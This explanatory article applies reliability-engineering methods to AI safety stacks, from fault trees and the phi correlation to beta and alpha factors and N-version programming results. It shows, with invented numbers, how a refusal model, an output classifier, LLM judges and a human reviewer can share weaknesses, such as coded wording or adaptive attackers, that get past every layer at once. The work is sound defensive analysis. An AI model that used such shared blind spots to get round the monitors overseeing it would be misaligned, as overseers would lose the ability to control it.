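# Shared causes of failure in AI harm trees: when safeguards and attack steps are not independent

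## How a harm tree combines probabilities and where it assumes independence

Fault trees and event trees are diagrams for estimating how likely an accident is when too few have happened to calculate a rate. An analyst breaks the accident into smaller events, assigns each a probability and combines the numbers by fixed rules. Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and the nuclear industry adopted it in the following decades. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in NASA's manual, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, that an early calculation for Apollo gave an unacceptably low chance of success, which discouraged NASA from using such methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Researchers now draw harm trees, which are fault trees or event trees for harms that AI systems cause or help to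 cause.

An analyst builds a fault tree by working back from the harm to its causes, and an event tree by working forward from a first event to its consequences. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch one of each in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Their fault tree traces an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election back to causes such as convincing synthetic media and human overseers who fail to spot the fakes. Their event tree begins with the release of a model that can write very good phishing schemes, then branches on whether attackers adapt it, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. A large risk assessment usually needs an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree for each safety system that might fail along the way.

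If the small events are independent, meaning that one occurring does not change the probability of the others, the probability that they all occur is the product of their individual probabilities. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook cases where the events are not independent.

### One harmful request, three safeguards

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for harmful instructions, and three safeguards could stop them from getting an answer. The first is trained refusal, meaning the developer has trained the model to decline such requests. The second is an output classifier, a separate program that scores the answer and blocks it if the score is too high. The third is a human reviewer, who reads any answer that gets past the first two before it is sent. Each safeguard has a miss rate of 10%, which means that on its own it fails to stop one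 in ten of a broad set of harmful requests.

(Real systems use other kinds too. A rule filter blocks text that matches fixed patterns. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its words. A guard model is a language model that someone has trained or prompted to classify requests, answers or actions as harmful. Developers usually make both the deployed model and the guard model from a base model, the pretrained network that exists before any of this specialised training.)

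The event tree for this example begins when a harmful request arrives. At the first fork, the model refuses or complies. At the second, the classifier blocks the answer or passes it, and at the third, the reviewer stops it or approves it. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the model refuses 900. The classifier blocks 90 of the remaining 100, and the reviewer stops 9 of the remaining 10. One harmful answer gets out, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

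The fault tree has "harmful answer reaches the requester" at the top. Below it is an AND gate, and below the gate are three basic events: the refusal fails, the classifier fails, and the reviewer fails. A basic event is one that the analyst assigns a probability and does not break down further. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below the gate happen, while an OR gate requires at least one. To calculate the top event's probability, the analyst finds every minimal combination of basic events that would cause it, multiplies the probabilities within each combination, and adds the products. This tree has only one such combination, so the probability is again 0.001.

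If the safeguards fail independently, the figure of 0.001 is their joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that get past every safeguard in the set. Nobody has checked whether they fail independently.

### The step that assumed independence

The calculation assumed independence at the second fork by using the classifier's overall miss rate of 10%. The classifier there checks only the 100 harmful requests that have already got past the refusal training, and those may well be atypical: unusually worded, disguised as something innocent, or in a language that the developers neglected. The right number for that fork is a conditional probability, the chance that the classifier misses a request *given that* the refusal training has missed it. The calculation also used an overall rate instead of a conditional one at the third fork.

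For two events A and B, the exact rule at an AND gate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The probability that A and B both happen is always P(A) times P(B given A). The analyst assumes independence only when writing P(B) in place of P(B given A). Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the true result may then be well above the product. In the extreme case, B happens whenever A does, so P(B given A) is 1 and the gate's result is P(A). For the three safeguards, that would mean a joint miss rate of 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 that multiplication gives.

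An event tree puts events in order, which prompts the analyst to ask what has already happened before each one. The inputs to an AND gate have no order, so the analyst can more easily skip that question. The NASA handbook addresses this by labeling the second box "B given the occurrence of A". The formulas in some AI risk models include similar conditions. Touzet and colleagues describe a model by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone misuses it. The notation is correct, but the accuracy of the result depends on whether the second and third numbers come from cases in which the earlier events had actually happened.

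Suppose instead that the reviewer in the example sees only the answers that the classifier escalates. This arrangement is realistic. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a stack of automatic checks on the actions of AI agents, and each check could return a "review" verdict that sends the case to a human. The reviewer never sees an answer that the classifier does not escalate, so the reviewer's miss rate on those answers is 100%, however careful the reviewer is, and the joint miss rate is at least 0.01.

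The argument for stacking safeguards is strong when their failures are independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. The first figure is low enough to fall under a rule of thumb in the handbook, which calls top-event probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" because they generally show that the analyst has left out some more likely way for the accident to happen.

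Often the analyst has left out a common cause, one condition that makes two or more basic events happen together. The handbook's examples include a design flaw that several parts share and check valves that were installed backwards and never tested afterwards. It also gives an example with three redundant parts that each fail one time in a thousand. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a billion. But if just 1% of a part's failures come from a cause that also disables the other two (engineers call this fraction the beta factor), that cause alone makes all three fail one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. All three parts still fail together 100 times less often than one part fails alone, but independence would have made it a million times less often.

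### Measuring dependence with phi

Most of the interesting cases fall between full independence and perfect correlation, and phi measures where a pair of safeguards falls in that range. It is calculated from a set of harmful requests. Each safeguard gets a column with a 1 for every request it misses and a 0 for every request it stops, and phi is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

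A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. For columns of 0s and 1s, the covariance is the joint miss rate minus the product of the separate miss rates p1 and p2, and the standard deviation of a column is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p1 p2 + phi × √( p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2) ).

This is an identity, so it holds whatever makes the safeguards fail together. With two miss rates of 10%, the square root is 0.09, so at phi = 0.4 the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, compared with 0.01 from multiplying the two rates.

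A correlation of 0.4, which would be moderate in many fields, multiplies the joint miss rate here by 4.6. That correlation is close to the typical value that Yang measured between pairs of language models judging the same actions. Once the first safeguard has missed, the second misses 46% of the time (0.046 / 0.1). A classifier that stops 90% of harmful answers when tested alone therefore stops only 54% of those that reach it after the first safeguard has missed them.

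Phi cannot reach 1 when two safeguards have different miss rates. Yang gives its maximum as √( p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)) ), where p1 is the smaller miss rate and p2 the larger. If one safeguard misses 1% of cases and the other 10%, the maximum is about 0.30, and at that value the worse safeguard misses every case the better one misses. A phi of 0.3 can therefore mean mild dependence for one pair and total dependence for another, so comparing pairs by phi also requires their miss rates.

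Phi also describes only pairs of safeguards, so it does not determine how often all three fail together. If every pair in the example has a phi of 0.4, each pair fails together on 46 requests in 1,000. All three could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 46 of the 1,000, depending on whether the pairs fail on the same requests or on different ones. Bounding risk under unknown dependence, when even the pairwise figures are missing, is a separate problem.

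### Which way the error goes

In the cases so far, assuming independence has made the system look safer than it is, because the events combined at an AND gate were positively dependent. At an OR gate, assuming that positively dependent events are independent makes the system look more dangerous than it is.

In the earlier example, two safeguards each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. If the misses are independent, 10 requests get past both safeguards and 190 get past at least one. If phi is 0.4, the number that get past both rises to 46. Each safeguard still misses 100, so the number that get past at least one falls to 154. If the safeguards miss exactly the same requests, both numbers are 100.

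| Two events, each with probability 0.1 | AND gate: both happen | OR gate: at least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| Phi = 0.4 | 0.046 | 0.154 |
| Always together | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The general rule for the last column is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). For fixed P(A) and P(B), positive dependence raises P(A and B) and so lowers P(A or B).

Harm trees contain many OR gates. One appears wherever an attacker has several routes and needs only one to work. Another applies to false alarms. Yang points out that a stack of safeguards lets a harmful action through only if every layer misses it, but raises a false alarm if any layer does. If the layers raise false alarms on the same harmless requests, a developer who assumes independence will overestimate how many ordinary users the stack obstructs.

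Assuming independence is more dangerous at an AND gate than at an OR gate. With three events at 10%, it can make an AND gate's result a hundred times too low (0.001 against 0.1), but an OR gate's result at most 2.7 times too high (0.271 against 0.1). Stamatelatos and colleagues note that adding the input probabilities at an OR gate never understates the result, whatever the dependence. Multiplying them at an AND gate can understate it. In a tree with both kinds of gate, the errors partly offset each other, and which is larger depends on the tree. Assuming independence does the most harm when many safeguards sit under one AND gate.

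Negative dependence reverses both effects. If one safeguard tends to catch what the other misses, the pair fails less often than multiplying their failure rates predicts. Negative dependence can also help the attacker. Touzet and colleagues describe a phishing campaign in which the attacker learns from the first 100 failures before making attempt 101. The attempts form an OR gate because one success is enough, and each failure makes the next attempt more likely to work. A model that treats the attempts as independent and identical will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

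### Couplings in AI systems

At least five things can make the events in an AI harm tree dependent on one another. The most direct is a shared base model or supplier. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research review, reports that checkers built on language models often fail for the same reasons as the models they check, and that even models from different providers make correlated errors.

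Shared difficulty can make safeguards fail together even when they have no parts in common, because some requests are harder to recognise or resist whatever the safeguard's design. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an experiment on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusal training. It traces much of the association between defences to how readily the undefended model produces each harmful behaviour.

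An adaptive attacker, who changes the attempt in response to the safeguards, makes the safeguards' failures more dependent on each other by deliberately searching for wording that gets past all of them at once.

The steps of an attack all depend on the model's general capability. A model that is better at one step of a cyberattack is probably better at the others, so the steps' probabilities of success rise together. Analysts cannot observe general capability directly and have to infer it from test results, so it is a latent common cause.

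The last dependence involves the human reviewer. A reviewer who reads an AI-written summary of the case, or sees the classifier's score before deciding, may approve the harmful answer for the same reason that the classifier passed it.

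## Adding a shared cause to the tree: explicit events and the beta factor

Reliability engineers have two standard ways to put a common cause into a fault tree. If they can name the cause, they make it a basic event and repeat that event under every safeguard it defeats. If they know only that some fraction of failures happen together, they represent that fraction with a beta factor. Both methods add a term for the shared failure to the calculation, and that term is often larger than the rest of the sum.

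### Drawing the cause as its own event

Suppose the chatbot whose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests shares a base model with its output classifier. That base model does not recognise a certain kind of coded wording as harmful, and no later training fixed this. The wording appears in 2% of harmful requests (an invented figure), and whenever it does, both the chatbot's refusal and the classifier fail.

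The analyst first labels the weakness W and splits each affected basic event in two. "The refusal fails" becomes an OR gate over W and R, where R covers every other reason for the refusal to fail. "The classifier fails" becomes an OR gate over W and K, where K covers every other reason for the classifier to fail, so W now appears in two places in the tree. The reviewer's failure, H, does not change.

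Next, the analyst lowers the probabilities of R and K. The 10% miss rate already includes requests with coded wording, so the refusal's miss rate on all other requests must be less than 10%. Solving 0.02 + 0.98 × r = 0.10 gives r = 0.0816, and the classifier's figure is the same. Leaving R at 10% would wrongly raise the refusal's overall miss rate to 11.8%.

Then comes the Boolean algebra. As drawn, the tree reads

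harmful answer gets out = (W or R) and (W or K) and H.

If W happens, both brackets are true. If W does not happen, both R and K must. So the two brackets reduce to "W, or else R and K together", and the whole expression becomes

harmful answer gets out = (W and H) or (R and K and H).

Those are the two minimal combinations of events that cause the harm. W and H occur together with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The probability of harm without W is 0.98 × 0.0816 × 0.0816 × 0.1 = 0.00065. The total is about 0.0027, compared with 0.001 under independence. Out of 100,000 harmful requests, 2,000 contain the coded wording, and the reviewer misses 200 of those. Another 65 get through for unrelated reasons.

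The simplification is essential because each OR gate still comes to 10%, so an analyst who draws W twice but then multiplies the three branches gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 again. Fault-tree software avoids this by treating boxes with the same name as the same event. If the two W boxes have even slightly different labels, the software treats them as independent events.

Now suppose the reviewer reads a summary of each answer written by a model made from the same base model, and the summary leaves out the harm whenever the coded wording is present. W then goes under the reviewer's branch too. Since W alone is now enough to make all three safeguards fail, the expression simplifies to "W, or else R and K and H". The probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³, or about 0.0205. That is about 20 times the independent figure and nearly eight times the figure for a weakness that doesn't affect the reviewer.

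Knowing which safeguards W defeats therefore matters more than knowing exactly how common it is. If W were half as common, at 1% of requests, but still defeated all three safeguards, the total would be about 0.011, about four times the total for a 2% weakness that defeats only two.

How reliably W defeats a safeguard matters just as much. If coded wording gets past each of the three safeguards only half the time, independently, and each overall miss rate stays at 10%, the total drops from 0.021 to 0.0033. In the tree, the analyst would place W under an AND gate with a second event, "the safeguard misses the coded wording", and would need a probability for that event too.

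A fairly rare cause can account for a noticeable correlation. With W present in 2% of requests, the phi between the refusal and the classifier is 0.18, and it would rise to 0.4 if W were present in 4.3%.

### The beta factor

Often nobody can name the shared weakness, but there is reason to think one exists. The engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta factor for this situation in the mid-1970s, in his work on redundant safety systems in nuclear reactors.

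Let Q be the probability that any one safeguard misses. Assume that a fraction beta of its misses come from a cause that makes every other safeguard miss too. That cause then has probability beta × Q, which leaves (1 − beta) × Q for misses that happen independently. All the safeguards miss if the common cause occurs or if each one misses independently. For three safeguards,

joint miss rate = beta × Q + ((1 − beta) × Q)³.

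(Adding the two terms counts some cases twice, but here the error is under a tenth of a percent.)

With Q = 0.1 and beta = 0.1, the common term is 0.01 and the independent term is 0.09³ ≈ 0.0007. The sum is about 0.011, and 93% of it comes from the common term.

The beta factor model is the explicit tree without the name of the shared cause. The coded wording that defeated all three safeguards occurred in 2% of requests, which is a fifth of each safeguard's 10% miss rate, so beta is 0.2. Putting 0.2 into the formula gives 0.0205, as before.

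The table applies the same formula, with beta at 0.1, to stacks of different sizes.

| Safeguards, each missing 10% | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 |

Adding a fourth safeguard cuts the joint miss rate by 90% if the safeguards fail independently, but by only 6% with a beta of 0.1. Yang proposes measuring a stack of safeguards by the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would give the same joint miss rate. By this measure, with a beta of 0.1, three safeguards are equivalent to 1.97 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 2.00.

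A developer in this position does better to reduce the common-cause term. Halving beta lowers the joint miss rate of three safeguards from 0.0107 to 0.0059. Adding a fourth safeguard that does not share the common cause, and fails independently of the rest, lowers it to 0.0011. The formula cannot represent such a safeguard because it assumes that every safeguard shares the cause. The table's floor of 0.01 follows from that assumption, so it is not evidence that extra safeguards are useless in practice.

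### Telling two failures from three

In the beta-factor model, a safeguard either misses alone or misses along with all the others. With two safeguards, these are the only possibilities. With three or more, the model leaves out causes that defeat two or more safeguards but not all of them, so it tends to overstate how often all the safeguards fail together.

The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each extra component. Beta becomes the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with *at least one* other component. Gamma is the fraction of those shared failures that also disable a third component, delta is the fraction of those that also disable a fourth, and so on. For three safeguards, the probability that one cause defeats all of them is beta × gamma × Q. The probability that one cause defeats a particular pair but not the third is ½ × beta × (1 − gamma) × Q, with the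 ½ included because each safeguard belongs to two pairs.

With Q and beta at 0.1 as before and gamma at 0.5, the joint miss rate has three main parts:

- one cause defeats all three safeguards: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0050
- one cause defeats a pair and the third misses independently: 3 × 0.0025 × 0.09 = 0.0007
- all three miss independently: 0.09³ = 0.0007

The total is 0.0064, where the plain beta factor gave 0.0107.

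Gamma is awkward to estimate from an incident log, which usually lists events and how many components failed in each. The alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu first proposed in 1987, starts from such a list. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted common-cause models. Alpha-1 is the share of failure events in which exactly one component of the group fails, alpha-2 the share in which exactly two fail, and alpha-3 the share in which three fail.

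Alphas are shares of *events*, while beta is a share of one component's *failures*. Suppose a log has 100 events, of which 90 involve one component, 6 involve two and 4 involve all three. Alpha-2 and alpha-3, the shares of events involving two and three components, add up to 0.10. But the 100 events contain 90 + 12 + 12 = 114 component failures, of which 24 were shared, so beta is 24/114, or 0.21. Adding the alphas gives the right beta for a plant that tests its redundant pumps in turn, one at each test date, and checks the others only if that one fails. For a benchmark that runs every safeguard on every request, beta has to be calculated from component failures. Adding the alphas in this example would give 0.10, about half the right value.

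### Where the published values come from

Much of the public data comes from US nuclear plants. Idaho National Laboratory keeps the database of failures that analysts use to estimate the parameters. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) is an early manual written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's research institute. The NRC later added a second set of guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485.

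That database includes a failure as a common-cause event only if two or more components in the same system of one plant fail or degrade close together in time, from a single shared cause other than the failure of other equipment. Many events are only partial, so the analysts give them fractional weights. For example, they might record three pumps that degraded without quite failing as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

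*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) is the latest regular update of the estimates and covers 2006 to 2020. In that period the database recorded 43 common-cause events among components that failed when called upon, such as pumps that did not start, against about 2,189 independent failures. For a group of three such components, alpha-2 averages 0.010 and alpha-3 averages 0.0044. When an analyst has no data on a type of component, Ma and Kvarfordt recommend starting values of 0.0144 and 0.0047, which correspond to a beta of 0.019 and a gamma of 0.245. The starting values are roughly half those in the previous set, which drew on data from 1991 to 2005.

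The values behind these averages vary widely. The 90% range around the starting value of alpha-3 runs from 0.0000002 to 0.022, so an analyst with no data knows little more than that a triple failure is uncommon. Among the ten kinds of component with the highest parameters, which include the screens and strainers that keep debris out of cooling water, alpha-3 runs from 0.013 to 0.061. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting values for strainers are two to three times the generic ones, while those for pumps and generators are 40% to 70% lower. It recommends replacing the generic estimates with newer, component-specific ones drawn from the same 15 years of data.

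The chance of a shared failure also depends on the cause. By Ma and colleagues' figures, when one motor-driven pump in a group of two fails to start, the chance that the other fails with it averages 1.1%, but it is 3.5% if the cause was environmental, such as debris or extreme temperature. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines this approach of estimating separate parameters for each kind of cause. Ma and colleagues think the approach is difficult to apply in practice because the database's categories of cause often don't match the lapse that an inspector is trying to assess.

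Industries without such records use scoring tables. Under IEC 61508-6, an international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers award points for measures such as physical separation, diversity of design, testing and staff training, then look up beta from the total. The table gives 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The 2010 edition halves the looked-up value when three redundant channels must all fail, to allow roughly for causes that disable only two. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that operators of British gas-cooled reactors also normally use beta factors from a scoring scheme, the Unified Partial Method. These schemes still rely on engineers' judgement, but they make it consistent and open to inspection.

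### Do the values carry over to AI?

The formulas carry over, since they are only probability. The values mostly do not.

Beta factors describe groups of near-identical hardware. NRC staff, following the older guidelines, define a common-cause group as components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. They also worry that modelling uncertainty, including how analysts define these groups, can make common-cause failure look more likely than it is. Two guard models made from the same base model could reasonably count as such a group. A refusal-trained model, a rule filter and a human reviewer are too different to form one, so no single beta describes them.

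Yang's tests of automatic checks on AI agents' actions show that beta can vary widely within one stack. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did (29 of 560). These figures count an action as stopped if the check escalated it to a human. Fitting the two-safeguard version of the formula to the counts gives a beta of about 0.46, though with so few joint misses, anything from about 0.3 to 0.6 is plausible. Yang also paired a judge with a layer of fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% on its own. In that pairing, 1.3% got past both, slightly less than the 1.4% expected if the misses were independent, so the best-fitting beta is zero.

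The next table applies three betas to the running example, where each safeguard misses 10%: a nuclear beta, the highest beta in the IEC table, and the beta fitted to Yang's judges.

| Source of beta | Beta | Two safeguards miss together | Three safeguards miss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| US nuclear starting value | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Highest value in IEC 61508-6 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
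| Fitted to two of Yang's judges | 0.46 | 0.049 | 0.046 |

(The bottom-right figure is the shakiest, because it assumes that whatever defeats two judges always defeats a third.)

The nuclear value hardly changes the result for two safeguards because the safeguards fail so often. In the NASA handbook's example, where each part fails only one time in a thousand, the nuclear beta and gamma make a triple failure about 4,700 times as likely as independence predicts. For three safeguards that each miss 10%, the same beta and gamma raise the chance that all three miss from 0.001 to only 0.0016. An analyst who copies a nuclear beta into an AI harm tree can therefore report having accounted for dependence when the answer has barely changed.

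The formula also runs into trouble when miss rates differ, because it uses one Q for every safeguard. Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of requests and another misses 10%. Applying a beta of 0.2 to the larger rate gives a common term of 2%, but the two cannot both miss 2% of requests when one misses only 1%. Applying beta to the smaller rate avoids the contradiction, though beta then no longer describes the safeguard with the higher miss rate. With an explicit event, the analyst avoids this problem by giving the cause one probability and working out each safeguard's remaining misses separately. The cause's probability cannot exceed the smallest miss rate among the safeguards it always defeats.

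AI also has no counterpart to the Idaho database. Even the nuclear estimates are running short of data, partly because the plants have so few common-cause failures. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020, and they think a new estimation method may be necessary. Nuclear analysts can pool 15 years of records because a pump from 2006 resembles one from 2020. But an AI developer may replace a model within months, and a beta estimated for the old stack may be wrong for the new one.

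Unlike pump failures, safeguard failures can also depend on whether someone is looking for them. In the coded-wording example, 2% of harmful requests happen to contain the wording, but an attacker who discovers the weakness can use that wording in every request. For that attacker, W has probability 1, and if the wording defeats all three safeguards, the joint miss rate is also 1. A beta estimated from ordinary requests does not account for this.

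### Counting one cause twice

An analyst may want to include both an explicit event for the known weakness and a beta factor for whatever else the safeguards share. This is sensible, but it can count the weakness twice.

Suppose a developer estimates beta by running the stack from the earlier example, where coded wording (W) defeats all three safeguards, on a large benchmark. The benchmark includes coded wording at its usual 2%, so the estimate is about 0.2, all of it due to W. If the analyst then adds W to the tree and also applies the beta of 0.2 to each safeguard's full 10% miss rate, the tree contains two common terms of 0.02 each. The joint miss rate is then 0.040, about double the correct 0.021.

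The remedy is to take the named cause out of the data first. The analyst removes the benchmark requests that contain coded wording, measures the miss rates and beta again on the remaining requests, and uses those values in the rest of the tree. Here the remaining beta would be zero. If it were 0.1, the total would be 0.02 + 0.98 × (0.1 × 0.0816 + (0.9 × 0.0816)³), or about 0.028. The nuclear estimates follow the same principle. Ma and Kvarfordt explain that, since the 2015 update, the queries behind the parameters have excluded events that the plant models already represent explicitly.

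This is harder with AI safeguards than with pumps, because someone has to decide which misses belong to W. Sorting the requests is easy if the weakness is a particular cipher or a neglected language, but if the weakness is that the base model does not understand this kind of harm, two people could sort the same benchmark differently and get different betas.

### Choosing between them

An explicit event is the better choice whenever the analyst can name the cause and say which safeguards it defeats. It can represent unequal miss rates and causes that affect only some of the safeguards. It also lets a developer compare designs. For example, rebuilding the classifier on a different base model would remove W from the classifier's branch and cut the joint miss rate from 0.021 to 0.0027, if the new base model doesn't share the weakness. With a beta factor, the developer would know only that beta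 should fall and would have to guess by how much.

Nuclear analysts take a similar view of digital control systems, where one failure can disable many pieces of equipment at once. Ma and colleagues say that risk models should represent those dependencies explicitly, and that the usual ratio parameters are unsuitable for them. An AI model that several safeguards rely on is much more like a digital control system than like a set of similar pumps.

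Explicit events cover only the causes somebody thought of. A beta factor can allow for the rest, and it can serve as the main method for a group of similar safeguards, such as several guard models with comparable miss rates. It is also a quick way to check whether dependence matters. If a decision would be the same at a beta of 0.02 and at 0.5, the analyst can stop there. If the decision would change, a single borrowed value will not settle it, and the developer needs to measure joint misses on the actual stack. The Greek letter and alpha-factor models are worth the extra parameters only when those tests find enough joint misses to distinguish double failures from triple failures, and 29 shared misses between two judges would be little data to start with.

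Both repairs treat the common cause as either present or absent. That works for a cipher or a shared server, but it works poorly when requests range gradually from easy to hard. In that case, every safeguard becomes a little more likely to miss as the requests get harder, and there is no single event to draw in the tree.

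## Why separately built safeguards can fail on the same inputs

Safeguards with no parts in common still tend to fail together when some requests are harder to catch than others. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Its supporters hoped that programmers who worked apart would make different mistakes, so a majority of the versions would rarely be wrong at once.

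### The Eckhardt-Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that building programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent. Their model applies directly to safeguards. Developers might have built many different safeguards for a particular job, and the difficulty of a request is the share of those possible safeguards that would miss it. Building one safeguard amounts to drawing at random from this population, and building two separately amounts to two independent draws.

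For any single request, the two safeguards then really are independent. If the request has difficulty d, both miss it with probability d × d. The joint miss rate is the average of d² over all harmful requests, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

joint miss rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

Multiplying the two miss rates gives only the first term and leaves out the variance. In this model, the product therefore understates the joint miss rate unless every request is equally difficult, in which case the variance is zero and the product is exact.

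Suppose 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests are hard, with a difficulty of 0.55, and the other 900 are easy, with a difficulty of 0.05. On average, the first safeguard misses 55 hard requests and 45 easy ones, or 10% of the total. Hard requests therefore make up 55% of what reaches the second safeguard, up from 10%. It misses about 30 of the 55 hard requests and 2 of the 45 easy ones. The joint miss rate is 3.25%, compared with 1% if the safeguards failed independently, and phi is 0.25.

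Even when inputs are easy on average, separately built safeguards may not fail independently, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which programs fail on an average of only 0.58% of inputs. Two of them still fail together on 0.37% of inputs, 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently, because the failures are concentrated on a few inputs.

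The argument also applies to hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends a similar model of redundant hardware, in which the operating environment takes the place of the input.

A model in which inputs vary in difficulty and a beta-factor model can give the same joint miss rate for two safeguards but very different rates for three or more. In the example, a beta of 0.27 reproduces the pair's joint miss rate of 3.25%.

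| Safeguards, each missing 10% | Independent | Difficulty varies | Beta of 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00025 | 0.027 |

With ten safeguards, the two models differ by a factor of about 100. When difficulty varies, each extra safeguard still catches 45% of the hard requests that reach it, so the joint miss rate keeps falling. It would stop falling only if some requests had a difficulty of 1, meaning no safeguard in the population could catch them. Joint misses from a single pair are not enough to determine which model is right, so a developer who wants to know what a fifth layer would add has to test at least three safeguards together.

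Voting is riskier than stacking because adding a judge can raise the miss rate, which never happens in a stack where any safeguard can block a request. In a majority vote, a larger panel is more likely to miss a harmful request that more than half the population misses. With the difficulties above, a panel of three judges misses 6.4% of harmful requests, five miss 6.0%, seven miss 6.1%, and a very large panel misses 10%, the same as one judge. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar case in which seven was the best number of versions. In a milder example of theirs, where no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail, more versions always help. However, getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, while five would be enough if failures were independent.

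These figures are averages over the safeguards that developers might have built. A particular pair can do better or worse, and the two safeguards may even miss entirely different requests. The model gives an analyst reason to expect positive dependence before testing, but it does not show how strong that dependence is in a given stack.

### Building safeguards by different methods

The model assumes that both safeguards come from the same population, so a request that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If a developer builds the safeguards by methods A and B, each request has two difficulties, one for each method, and

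joint miss rate = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

A covariance can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. It is negative if requests that are hard for A tend to be easy for B.

With the same numbers, 10% of requests are still hard for each method, but they need not be the same requests. If both methods have the same hard requests, the joint miss rate is 3.25%, as before. If half of A's hard requests are also hard for B, the rate falls to 2%. If only a tenth are, it is exactly 1%, the same as if the methods failed independently. If none are, it is 0.75%, which is lower than if they failed independently. Engineers call the deliberate use of different methods forced diversity.

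Forced diversity can raise the combined miss rate if the second method is worse. Suppose B is a crude filter that misses 40% of requests of every kind, so its misses are independent of A's. A and B together miss 4% of requests, while two safeguards built by method A miss 3.25%. A developer therefore has to consider both diversity and solo miss rate when choosing the second safeguard.

There is little evidence that difficulties can be negatively correlated. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two experiments with programs. It was positive in one and negative in the other, though Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one". They also doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. A correlation of zero looks more attainable, and Yang's pairing of text-matching rules with a language-model judge came close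 to it, as one would expect if the actions that are hard for a fixed pattern are not especially hard for a language model.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The tests were different for each version because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

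Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. The programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed.

Based on their individual failure rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

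Some pairs were far more dependent than that tenfold excess suggests. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

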